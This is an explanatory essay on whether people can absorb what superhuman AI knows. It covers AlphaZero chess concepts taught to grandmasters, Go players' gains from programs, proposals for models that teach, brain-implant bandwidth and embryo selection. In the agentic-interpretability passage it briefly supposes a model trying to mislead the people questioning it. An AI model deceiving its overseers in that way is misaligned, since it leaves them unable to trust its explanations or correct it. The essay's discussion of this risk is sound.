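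Tom's Hardware reports that validating the work could take years, and that researchers interviewed by The Verge found nonsensical explanations and results that other people had already proved. More important for uplift, it also reports a worry that mathematicians may be unable to build on the results because they don't know how the model reached them. Mathematicians who struggle with a hard problem often invent methods that work on other problems, and if they receive only the answer, they may miss those methods, which are the most useful part.

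However, an unreadable paper may contain a fairly simple idea that is badly explained, as many papers by humans do. OpenAI had people edit the Riemann paper for readability, and it has promised clearer explanations in future, along with workshops and conferences on understanding the results. Earlier, in May 2026, OpenAI released a machine's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claims that this work has already inspired further developments. If so, some people must have understood it well enough to use it.

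The manuscripts therefore show that machines can produce results faster than people can absorb them, but not that any of the results are beyond human understanding. The manuscripts are also unusually easy to check, whereas no program can confirm that a pension reform is a good idea.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

A team from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford tried to extract new chess ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to people. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became better at chess than any human by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Chess suits this experiment because people have recorded what they know about it for centuries, and a strong program can check whether a student has found the right move.

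McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, detected many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. This is some evidence that AlphaZero and humans think about chess in overlapping ways, which would help with teaching, because a student needs some ideas in common with the teacher. McGrath and colleagues mostly looked for concepts that humans already had, but Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ones that humans lacked.

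Schut and colleagues' method relies on the long list of numbers, *z*, that each layer of AlphaZero's network produces to represent a position. They assumed that a concept corresponds to another list of the same length, *v*. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a score, *v·z*, for how strongly the concept is present.

To find *v*, they used the fact that AlphaZero searches ahead and prefers some continuations to others. If it prefers a continuation because of a plan, the plan should be more strongly present in the positions along that continuation than in the positions along a rejected one. They therefore required that

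*v·z* (preferred line) ≥ *v·z* (rejected line)

at each step, and reversed the inequality for plans that aim to avoid something. From the lists that met these conditions they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, ignoring plus and minus signs. This tends to make most entries zero, which removes irrelevant information. Nobody had to name the concept in advance.

To decide where in the network to look, the team fed it 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games, and counted how many independent directions the resulting lists of numbers covered. In the last layer of the main part of the network, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857, which suggested that AlphaZero's games contained something that human games did not. To find difficult ideas, the team started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero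 disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale, so it would be expected to score about 61 per cent against the weaker one.

This produced many candidate concepts, which had to pass two tests. To test *teachability*, the researchers used as a student an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. A concept passed if this training helped the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student had to agree with the teacher on less than a fifth of the best moves, and this requirement removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

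To test for *novelty*, they tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from the patterns in AlphaZero's games and then from those in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first test, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

The students were four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles. Each first tried to solve a set of puzzles alone, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts without being told which concept a puzzle belonged to. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

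| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before teaching and 47 per cent after. Schut and colleagues give the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 percentage points, but the scores in the table imply 9. Of the 13 concepts, the grandmasters did better on eight after teaching, the same on three and worse on two.

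One of the puzzles illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, where a pawn could attack it, and retreated to that square after the pawn advanced. The pawn's advance weakened the opposing king, which made up for the apparently wasted move. Several moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade players normally avoid, and still come out ahead. The same sacrifice would have lost the game if the pawn had stayed on its original square.

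The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before teaching and two of four afterwards. Commenting on a second puzzle, the grandmaster could explain what AlphaZero's move protected and what it prepared, but called part of the plan "not natural". Explaining the move shows following, and finding such moves in new positions shows a small amount of command. But the researchers couldn't say exactly what the puzzles for one concept had in common. The grandmasters seem to have learned some of AlphaZero's ideas from examples, as people learn to recognise a composer's style, even though no one could define those ideas.

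The experiment is too small to show how well this kind of teaching works, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of the likely error due to chance) of 0.12. But scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, and with those results the usual calculation gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The puzzles after teaching may also have been easier by chance, since there were very few of them and the researchers assigned them at random.

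The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero positions, so the players may have improved simply because the teaching prompted them to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and argue that players of this strength look for unobvious ideas anyway, but a comparison group would have been stronger evidence.

The researchers had also selected the concepts for being easy to teach, at least to another program. The earlier version of AlphaZero probably already knew many of the rejected concepts, so their rejection doesn't mean that people couldn't learn them. But we can't infer from the experiment what share of AlphaZero's knowledge humans could acquire, and even these elite players still missed about half of the puzzles after teaching. The team chose them because it suspected that only people at the frontier of human knowledge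 could learn such concepts. If the team is right, such teaching could train a few expert auditors of an AI ruler, but it couldn't give every citizen the reasons for the ruler's decisions.

### What Go players learned

The board game Go provides evidence from many more people. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and within about a year players could download superhuman programs. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used the superhuman program KataGo to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move.

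The quality of human moves had changed little for 66 years, but it rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier. Before the programs appeared, moves that broke from familiar sequences scored about 0.6 points lower on the study's quality index than other moves. Afterwards they scored only about 0.1 points lower, because new moves had improved more than familiar ones.

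Players might have improved by memorising the programs' moves. To test this, Shin and colleagues looked at the roughly 60 per cent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and found that those had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, and by that point almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. Players also responded better immediately after an opponent departed from the program's recommendations, when a memorised sequence would not have helped. This is fairly strong evidence that they had learned something general about Go.

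Copying could be part of the explanation. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often humans choose the same move as a superhuman program, and suggests that people copy machine solutions and pass them on. A player who copies an opening can also come to understand why it works, and students of any subject usually do some of both.

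A natural experiment gives stronger evidence than timing alone that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study of Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the new programs during their service. These players did not improve significantly, while players with access did. According to the article, younger players gained considerably more than older ones, and the overall improvement levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years.

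That levelling off is a reason to be cautious about uplift through teaching. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has reached an Elo rating above 3,900, whereas DeepMind measured AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, at 5,185. If the Elo scale is reliable across so large a gap, the best human would score about one point in 1,600 games on average. Professionals have learned a lot from the programs but still play far below their level.

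The programs were improving as well. Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, lost three games to a version called AlphaGo Master in 2017 and said afterwards that not one human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, which quotes him, reports that AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11 a few months later. Anyone who had spent those months mastering AlphaGo Master's ideas would have been studying an outdated program.

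### Models that teach what they know

AlphaZero and the Go programs were not built to teach. They showed good moves, and people had to work out the reasons. A language model could do more, because it can hold a conversation and adapt to what a student says. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes deliberately training models to teach in this way. Been Kim also worked on the AlphaZero experiment.

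Interpretability research usually involves inspecting a model's internal workings. In what Kim and colleagues call agentic interpretability, the model helps explain itself. It tracks what the user knows and where she is confused, offers clarifications she hasn't asked for, and adjusts its approach over many turns of conversation. The aim is to make her better at predicting and understanding the model, as well as at the task itself.

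They borrow an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought people learn best from tasks they can't yet do alone but can do with guidance. Their hypothetical example is a chess tutor with AlphaZero's knowledge and a language model's ability to talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring. It could invent a label for one of its own concepts, set puzzles that use the concept and answer the player's questions about them. The label matters because the nearest human word may mean something slightly different.

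A tutor like this would address a weakness in the grandmaster experiment. The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's continuations but couldn't ask what was wrong with their own moves. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try a move and see how AlphaZero responds. An ordinary player might gain more from this than a champion, who can often work out the refutation alone.

The proposal depends on the model being cooperative. Kim and colleagues accept that conversation may miss important behaviour in a model that is trying to mislead people, and they recommend direct inspection for high-stakes safety work. Whether an AI's explanations are truthful is a separate problem from whether people can understand them. In 2025, Kim and colleagues wrote that it was a good time to develop such methods because models were still mostly cooperative and most of their knowledge was not yet superhuman. The OpenAI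 manuscripts suggest that less time remains to do this, at least in mathematics.

It would also be hard to tell whether the tutor was working. Each student's answers would affect what the model taught next, so every conversation would be different, and researchers couldn't easily repeat a lesson or compare two methods. A student may also feel that she understands something when she doesn't, and if the knowledge is beyond every human expert, nobody could write or grade a test to check.

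Mathematics may offer a way around this last difficulty. A model could teach mathematicians a concept from one of its proofs, and they could then try to prove something new with it without further help. Lean could check their proofs even if no human examiner understood the concept yet. If they succeeded more often than mathematicians who had only read the original manuscript, that would be good evidence that the teaching had worked.

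## Direct brain interfaces and how much they can carry

An AI tutor has to reach its student through her eyes and ears, and she has to answer with her voice or fingers. Supporters of brain interfaces hope to bypass all of these. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes Elon Musk, who said in 2018 that Neuralink's long-term purpose was to build a high-bandwidth link to the brain so that people could be "symbiotic with AI". Bandwidth is the amount of information a channel can carry each second. Musk said "we have a bandwidth problem" and called communicating through one's fingers "just too slow".

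On this view, much of the gap between humans and AI comes from how fast each can exchange information, and a good enough implant would narrow it. That would work only if people had far more to say than they can convey by speaking and writing. To give people what a superintelligence knows, the implant would also have to put knowledge into the brain better than reading does.

### From neurons to a cursor

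Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in a 2016 accident, received the first Neuralink implant in January 2024. Ashlee Vance's *LIFE* magazine cover story describes how a surgeon removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed very fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. His injury had cut the route from his brain to his muscles, but neurons in his motor cortex still became active when he tried to move his hand.

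Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode close to a neuron picks up the change in voltage, and the electronics count the spikes over a fraction of a second. One neuron may fire faster when the user tries to move left, another when he tries to move up. Neither is reliable alone, but a program that combines hundreds of them can make a good guess at the direction he intends. In a simple decoder, the cursor's horizontal speed is a weighted sum,

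*v* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

where each *r* is the recent firing rate on one electrode and each *w* is a weight. To find the weights, engineers ask the user to watch a cursor travel to a target and to try to move his hand along with it. The program then chooses the weights that best predict the movement from the firing. Another sum gives the vertical speed. Many newer decoders replace the sums with a neural network that does the same job.

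The user learns too, because he sees where the cursor goes wrong and corrects it. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), an enthusiast site's digest of Neuralink's own publications, participants start by trying to move a hand and within minutes stop thinking about the hand.

Speech implants work in much the same way, with electrodes in the brain areas that control the lips, tongue and throat. A program turns the attempted movements into likely sounds, and a language model picks the words that best fit those sounds.

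These devices measure activity in a small patch of the brain, and scientists already understood fairly well how that patch relates to movement. They do not read thoughts in general. A thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain, according to Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026). Aleph is developing a rival technology, but its point is fair. That sample is enough to steer a cursor, but thinking about a tax reform presumably involves neurons all over the brain.

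### Counting the bits

Engineers compare interfaces by how many bits a user can send per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so choosing one of 32 equally likely symbols conveys five bits. Interfaces make mistakes, and the standard formula for the information in one selection, which the neuroscientist Jonathan Wolpaw and his colleagues introduced to the field, allows for them:

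*B* = log₂*N* + *P* log₂*P* + (1 − *P*) log₂[(1 − *P*)/(*N* − 1)]

*N* is the number of options and *P* is the probability that the interface picks the one the user meant. The first term is what a perfect selection would convey, and the others subtract the cost of errors. With 32 options and 90 per cent accuracy:

- log₂32 = 5
- 0.9 × log₂0.9 ≈ −0.14
- 0.1 × log₂(0.1/31) ≈ −0.83

This gives about 4.0 bits per selection, so someone who makes one selection a second sends about 4 bits a second. Selecting twice as fast with the same accuracy doubles the rate, but having twice as many options raises it only to about 4.9 bits a second. The formula is exact only when every option is equally likely and errors are spread evenly among the wrong ones. It also ignores the time spent deleting mistakes.

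According to Tesla Mag, Neuralink says several participants have reached 8 to 10 bits a second when controlling a cursor, which it says is the average range for an able-bodied person using a mouse. It says one participant, called Nick, passed 10 in his first week. Others have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements.

Moving a cursor at ten bits a second produces much less than ten bits of English a second. Suppose Nick clicks on a 32-key keyboard without making mistakes. Each click conveys five bits, so he types two letters a second, or 24 words a minute. But English is predictable enough that each character adds only about one bit of new information, so he writes at about two bits a second unless software completes his words.

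The table converts several speeds to bits of English, assuming five characters per word and one bit per character. Apart from the 40-word figure, the speeds come from Zheng and Meister.

| Method | Words a minute | Bits of English a second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant decoding imagined handwriting (2021) | 18 | 1.5 |
| Implant decoding attempted speech (2023) | 62 | 5.2 |
| Neuralink, imagined finger movements (by January 2026) | up to 40 | 3.3 |
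| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Speaking at a comfortable pace for listeners | 160 | 13 |

The speech implant of 2023 got roughly a quarter of its words wrong when users could say anything they liked. A year later, a team at the University of California, Davis, reported an implant that got about 97 per cent right, in conversations at around 32 words a minute. That is a great help to someone who can't speak, but an ordinary typist manages around 50 words a minute and would gain no speed from the surgery.

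Comparisons between laboratories are also unreliable. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* used a different pointing test and measured 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second for a mouse, well below Neuralink's figure. The Brainfingers device, worn on the forehead, scored 0.3 to 0.5 bits a second. Neuralink's participants may well match a mouse on Neuralink's test, but the company ran the test and published the results itself.

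### The 10-bit estimate

Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, believe that people already communicate as fast as they think. From nearly a century of measurements, they estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, whereas the senses take in about a billion. Musk could reply that present implants are crude and that better ones will let people communicate as fast as they think, but if Zheng and Meister are right, people can do so without implants.

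Researchers estimate a person's information rate by asking how many different actions the person could have performed in a given time, ignoring any variation that makes no difference to the task. How hard a typist hits a key, for example, doesn't count. A typist working at 120 words a minute types ten characters a second, which at one bit per character is 10 bits a second. A random letter carries about five bits, but using that figure would overstate her rate, because typists slow down sharply when the letters are random.

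Her fingers may be slowing her down. To test this, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks in which people take in information first and move afterwards. One competitor who set a record for solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds before covering his eyes. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second. Competitors also tend to spend about as long looking at the cube as turning it, which suggests that their hands aren't much slower than their minds.

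Memory contests gave similar results. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds absorbed about 18 bits a second, and the record for memorising random binary digits over five minutes is equivalent to about 5 bits a second. Zheng and Meister conclude that Musk would communicate through his implant at about 10 bits a second and might as well use a telephone. They call his belief that he has much more to say "the Musk illusion". They suggest that because a person could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, she feels as if she could do them all at once.

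The estimate of about 10 bits a second is loose. The paper's table of results includes 28 to 45 bits a second for reading, 30 to 50 for recognising objects and 39 for speech. The speech figure is three times what the paper's own method gives for a narrator, probably because the study behind it assumed that listeners use only the previous syllable to predict the next one. Listeners who use the whole conversation can predict more of what comes next, so they learn less from each syllable. But even if the true figure is 50, it helps Musk's argument very little, because the argument requires people to have thousands or millions of bits a second to send.

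A better objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarises a published comment by the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, who argue that the unconscious control of movement carries far more information. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting unconscious signals would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Conscious tasks are the ones that matter for uplift, because sending an AI the many fast signals that stop a person from falling when she trips would not help her question the AI's budget.

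There may still be a faster stream of conscious thought that no task has measured. A mathematician may feel that she sees a whole proof at once, although she needs an hour to explain it. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) leaves the size of any such stream open, because every existing estimate comes from people acting through ordinary bodies. The Rubik's cube result is some evidence against a faster stream, but memorising a cube is slow, deliberate work and may not resemble having an insight.

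Jiang gives two reasons to doubt that the hidden stream is enormous. The first is that mammal brains differ several thousandfold in volume, yet their electrical rhythms have similar frequencies, perhaps because every brain has to coordinate with muscles that contract at similar speeds. If so, a brain that planned a thousand times faster than its body could act would have gained no evolutionary advantage from the extra speed. This argument is suggestive at best, since people can plan things they never do.

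His other reason applies even if the stream exists. While someone is deciding what to say, several candidate words may be active in her brain at once, along with words she has just read and words she is trying not to say. A precise enough implant could transmit them all. But she would mean only some of them, and picking those out takes attention, which is slow. Jiang concludes that better implants can bring large gains at first, because they bypass damaged nerves and reduce errors, but that later gains depend increasingly on how quickly a person can decide.

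Zheng and Meister also note that conscious thought seems to handle one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters examine continuations one after another, although considering a hundred at once would be a huge advantage. A brain interface that carried more data would not let them follow a second train of thought. Tony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering can overcome this limit. Changing the brain itself might, but that is a different project from connecting it to a computer.

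### A reply from an implant company

In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle accepts much of the case against Musk's claim, even though he runs Paradromics, a brain implant developer with a commercial interest in high data rates. He writes that if behaviour really carries under 100 bits a second, a device with complete access to someone's thoughts could send everything they wanted to do through a modem from 1959.

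Angle argues that the body could already express more than the mind supplies. If 14 groups of joints each had only ten possible positions, updated ten times a second, describing the body's posture would take about 465 bits a second, far more than people seem able to decide on in that time. He also doubts that feeding more data into the senses would make anyone think faster.

He defends powerful implants for other reasons. A device may need thousands of electrodes to recover 10 bits a second from the brain's noisy activity, just as a traffic camera has to take a sharp photograph to read the few characters on a number plate. The 10-bit estimate therefore does not show that a cheap headset will do.

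Angle also thinks decisions are a poor measure of experience. He imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a ball into one hoop when a screen shows a cat and into another when it shows a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision. A paralysed player could send that decision through a very simple interface and have a robot throw the ball, but most of the fun would be gone. Zheng and Meister propose that paralysed people control robots by voice and that blind people listen to descriptions of what is in front of them. Angle replies that many of these people want to move and see for themselves.

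He is right about that, and it justifies a good deal of medical research. It doesn't show that an implant would help a healthy person keep up with an AI, because restoring an experience that most people already have is a very different aim from raising intelligence.

### What engineers have written into the nervous system

Writing information into the brain matters more for raising intelligence than reading commands out of it, because understanding more depends on what comes in. The oldest success is the cochlear implant, which restores a form of hearing. A microphone picks up sound, a processor splits it into frequency bands, and up to about 20 electrodes in the inner ear stimulate the auditory nerve. More than a million have been implanted. They work because the inner ear is laid out by pitch, so engineers know which electrode to activate for a high note.

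Touch is at an earlier stage. In a 2021 experiment that Jiang cites, a paralysed man controlled a robotic arm through one set of electrodes while another set stimulated the area of his brain that handles touch. When the robot's hand gripped something, he felt it in his own hand. This sensation roughly halved the time he needed to pick up and move objects.

Sight has been harder to restore. Zheng and Meister call retinal implants, which stimulate surviving cells at the back of the eye, "altogether unsuccessful", because every recipient remained legally blind and the main companies went out of business. That verdict is now too harsh, because in a trial published in 2025, an implant called PRIMA gave 26 of 32 people with advanced macular degeneration a clinically meaningful improvement after a year, and many could read letters and words again. But the picture is black and white, and reading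 with it takes months of training.

In all these cases, engineers use a map that already exists in the brain. Neighbouring points on the skin correspond roughly to neighbouring points in the brain's touch area, and the visual system has a similar map of the scene in front of the eyes. The device supplies a rough pattern in about the right place, and the recipient's brain learns to interpret it.

Nobody has written a concept, a language or a skill into a human brain. Jiang explains why skills would be especially difficult. A pianist's ability depends on her hands and muscles, what she expects to hear and how she corrects mistakes, as well as on her motor cortex. If a device copied her brain activity into someone with shorter fingers, that person would miss the keys. Likewise, people learn to ride a bicycle by wobbling and correcting themselves until brain, body and bicycle settle into a stable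 pattern.

He thinks stimulation might speed up this sort of learning by giving richer feedback. He leaves open whether a device could write facts and abstract concepts, which don't depend on the learner's body and matter most for understanding a superintelligence.

### The brain's unknown data format

In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that screens already carry information from the internet into the brain, and that the visual system is very good at absorbing words. To improve on a screen, a brain implant would have to connect new knowledge "in just the right way" with a person's existing thoughts, beliefs and skills, and they say scientists are far from knowing the "data format" in which the brain holds any of these.

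Ordinary reading shows that learning depends little on how fast information is delivered. Xie and Alanwar give an average reading speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction. At that rate, a student could read a 90,000-word textbook on quantum mechanics in a little over six hours, but nobody learns the subject that quickly. She spends most of the course working out what the words mean, trying problems and finding out what she has misunderstood.

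Still, a few well-chosen words can convey a lot. Xie and Alanwar compare language to a codebook shared by speaker and listener, in which each word works like an index number for content already in the listener's head. "Fermat's Last Theorem" takes about a second to say, and a number theorist who hears it can recall years of study. A slow channel is therefore not much of an obstacle between two minds that share the same concepts. But a superintelligence may have concepts humans lack, as AlphaZero apparently did in chess, and people would first have to learn them.

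Writing concepts directly into the brain would avoid that labour, but nobody knows what changes to make. Most neuroscientists think the brain stores knowledge largely in the strengths of the connections between neurons. A brain has about 100 trillion connections, and no two people have the same pattern. A device that installed a theorem would have to find the right connections in one particular brain and adjust them without damaging whatever else they help to store. Present implants can make neurons fire, but they can't set the strengths of chosen connections across the brain.

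Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that this is impossible. Their objection is weaker against plans in which AI comes first and then raises human intelligence, because a superintelligence might find the brain's format. It is strong against the hope that interfaces will let humans keep up while AI develops, which they compare to building cyborg horses in 1908 to compete with the Model T. Even if someone could download experiences and run ten computers with her mind, they argue, an AI could do the same ten thousand times faster with a million computers. They also worry that AI researchers might use a half-understood version of the brain's format before biologists finish the work, which would speed up AI instead.

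A more modest device might leave the knowledge in the AI and send answers to the brain when the user wanted them. Licklider found that he spent most of his working time finding and arranging information, and an implant might save some of that time. But a person who receives an answer through an electrode understands it no better than if she had read it on a phone. Whether she would stay in control of such a partnership is also a separate question from its speed.

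### Neuralink's results and plans

Neuralink had put implants in 21 people by late January 2026, according to Tesla Mag, with trials open in the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. Most of the trials test whether paralysed people can safely control a computer. The CONVOY trial uses a robotic arm, and VOICE, which the company described in January as recently launched, is meant to restore speech. Among the recipients, Arbaugh has gone back to university to study neuroscience, a medical student uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day, and Nick has fed himself with a robotic arm.

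By November 2026 Neuralink counted more than 30 participants. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has allowed the company to begin a larger pivotal trial, called LINK, in people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Regulators normally use pivotal trials to decide whether a company may sell a device. The approval covers only the trial, and Neuralink has not said how many people will take part.

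The safety record also comes from Neuralink. Some of the threads in Arbaugh's brain pulled back after surgery. The company says that signals were better in 18 of the next 20 participants after it made changes, and that the device has caused no serious adverse events. Few people have received the implant, and most of them have had it for less than three years, so rare or slow-developing harms could easily have escaped notice.

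Musk's plans go well beyond this. Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk* quotes his announcement on December 31, 2025 that Neuralink would begin "high-volume production" in 2026 and move to almost fully automated surgery. The number of recipients rose from 21 in January to a little over 30 in November, which is not high volume, although factories can produce devices before surgeons implant them.

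In November 2026 Neuralink also received a US patent on an interface that is made partly of living cells and puts no wires in the brain, as Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes. Technicians would grow neurons outside the body and lay them on the surface of the brain, where they would grow into the tissue. A camera or electrodes would read the neurons' activity, and light would write signals to them. This might avoid some of the damage that threads cause. But a patent can cover an invention that has not yet worked in a person, and extra neurons would not by themselves solve the problem of what signals to write.

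### Merge Labs and the ultrasound approach

Merge Labs wants to avoid putting implants into brain tissue. The company announced itself in January 2026 with $252 million from investors including OpenAI. Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026) quotes its plan to connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes". The company also plans to send and receive information by methods such as ultrasound, which can reach deep into the body. Merge says it is thinking "in decades rather than years".

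The company has not explained in detail what the molecules would do. One of its founders, Mikhail Shapiro of the California Institute of Technology, is known for work on gas-filled proteins that show up on ultrasound scans, so the company may hope to make active neurons visible in a similar way. If that meant giving human neurons new genes, the procedure would not be minor, even without brain surgery.

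In June 2026, Aleph published an ultrasound image, made through an intact skull, that it believes is the most detailed image yet of the blood vessels in a living human brain. Active neurons draw in more blood, so changes in blood flow can indicate which parts of the brain are active. However, an image of blood vessels does not show what someone is thinking, and blood flow changes a second or more after neurons fire. That delay might not matter for detecting someone's mood, but it would make typing very slow. Merge's molecules might respond faster if they detected neural activity directly.

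OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the aim as bridging biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". It mentions no device, trial or result. OpenAI also expects AI to interpret people's intentions from "limited and noisy signals". This would make an interface easier to use, because the AI would guess more of what the user means. The user might get far more done with each bit she sends, but the AI would supply the extra detail.

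## Raising intelligence through biology and brain emulation

Unlike an interface, enhancement aims to improve the brain itself. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, also part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares propose shutting down frontier AI development and then making researchers one or two steps smarter than Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. A large number of these researchers would have years or decades to work out how to align a superintelligence before anyone built one.

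### Researchers smarter than von Neumann

Yudkowsky and Soares think that humans could solve the alignment problem in principle but are bad at telling when they have solved it. They compare AI researchers to alchemists, who often felt sure they were close to turning lead into gold. In most sciences, people can recover from such mistakes, but a mistake about a superintelligence might leave nobody alive to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want people who could reach the right answer from very little evidence, as Einstein did with general relativity, and who would expect an idea to work only when it does.

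They prefer this to asking an AI for the answer. An AI that could solve a problem too hard for the best humans would already be dangerous, and nobody could check whether its solution was safe. Enhanced humans would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else, at least if the changes were modest.

This argument is weak where it infers better judgement from higher intelligence. Isaac Newton was as clever as anyone of his time, yet he wrote about a million words on alchemy. Einstein spent much of his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that never worked. The psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reported in 2013 that intelligent people are hardly less prone than others to favour evidence for what they already believe. People far more intelligent than Newton might be different, but no such person is known, so this is untested. A programme that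 selected for test scores alone could produce very able researchers who were just as overconfident.

Yudkowsky and Soares are very uncertain whether the plan would work, although biotechnology researchers have told them of promising approaches. They call it the most promising of several options and want humanity to pursue others too. They accept that people might reasonably fear a power grab by enhanced people, and suggest choosing visibly altruistic candidates, enhancing them slowly and putting them in well-designed institutions.

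Their most important caveat is that the plan can't work while AI development continues. Even researchers far smarter than Einstein probably couldn't align a superintelligence in the middle of an arms race, so enhancement is "not a plan for how not to die in 2028 or 2032".

IQ gives a rough idea of how much enhancement they have in mind. Test designers set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, at 15. If scores followed a bell curve all the way up, the highest IQ among eight billion people would be about 195. No test can reliably measure scores that high, but a method that adds five points would fall far short of producing a group of people more intelligent than von Neumann.

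### Choosing among embryos

Parents can already buy one form of genetic selection. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors often create several embryos and transfer one to the womb. A laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA and calculate a *polygenic score*, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the best score. According to Live Science (2026), Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus sell this service, which aims to predict traits ranging from intelligence to heart disease and depression.

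The expected gain in IQ points, compared with choosing an embryo at random, is

gain = E[max of *n*] × 15 × √(*R*²/2)

Here *n* is the number of embryos and *R*² is the share of the differences in IQ between people that the score predicts. E[max of *n*] is how far the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. The formula halves *R*² because embryos from the same parents have only about half as much genetic variation as unrelated people. With ten embryos and a score that predicts 10 per cent of the variation:

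- E[max of 10] ≈ 1.54
- √(0.10/2) ≈ 0.224
- 1.54 × 15 × 0.224 ≈ 5.2 points

Choosing from more embryos helps surprisingly little. Choosing from twenty would add 6.3 IQ points, and choosing from a thousand would add about 11. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay by a critic of the technology, calls even ten healthy embryos quite optimistic.

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) gave a much higher estimate of 11.5 points from ten embryos, according to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016). It assumed that parents could choose among embryos whose genetic potential varied with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. In the formula, that means a score that predicts half of all variation in IQ, which did not exist then and does not exist now. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* started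 from the share of variation that common variants seemed to explain, about a third, and got an upper limit of 9 points.

Neither estimate accounts for how much of a genetic score's accuracy comes from home environment, which researchers have since measured. Suppose that children of graduates tend to inherit certain variants and also grow up in homes full of books. A score trained on the whole population will attribute some of the books' effect to the variants. This makes the score better at predicting which strangers will do well on a test, but it doesn't help parents choose between embryos that would all grow up in the same home.

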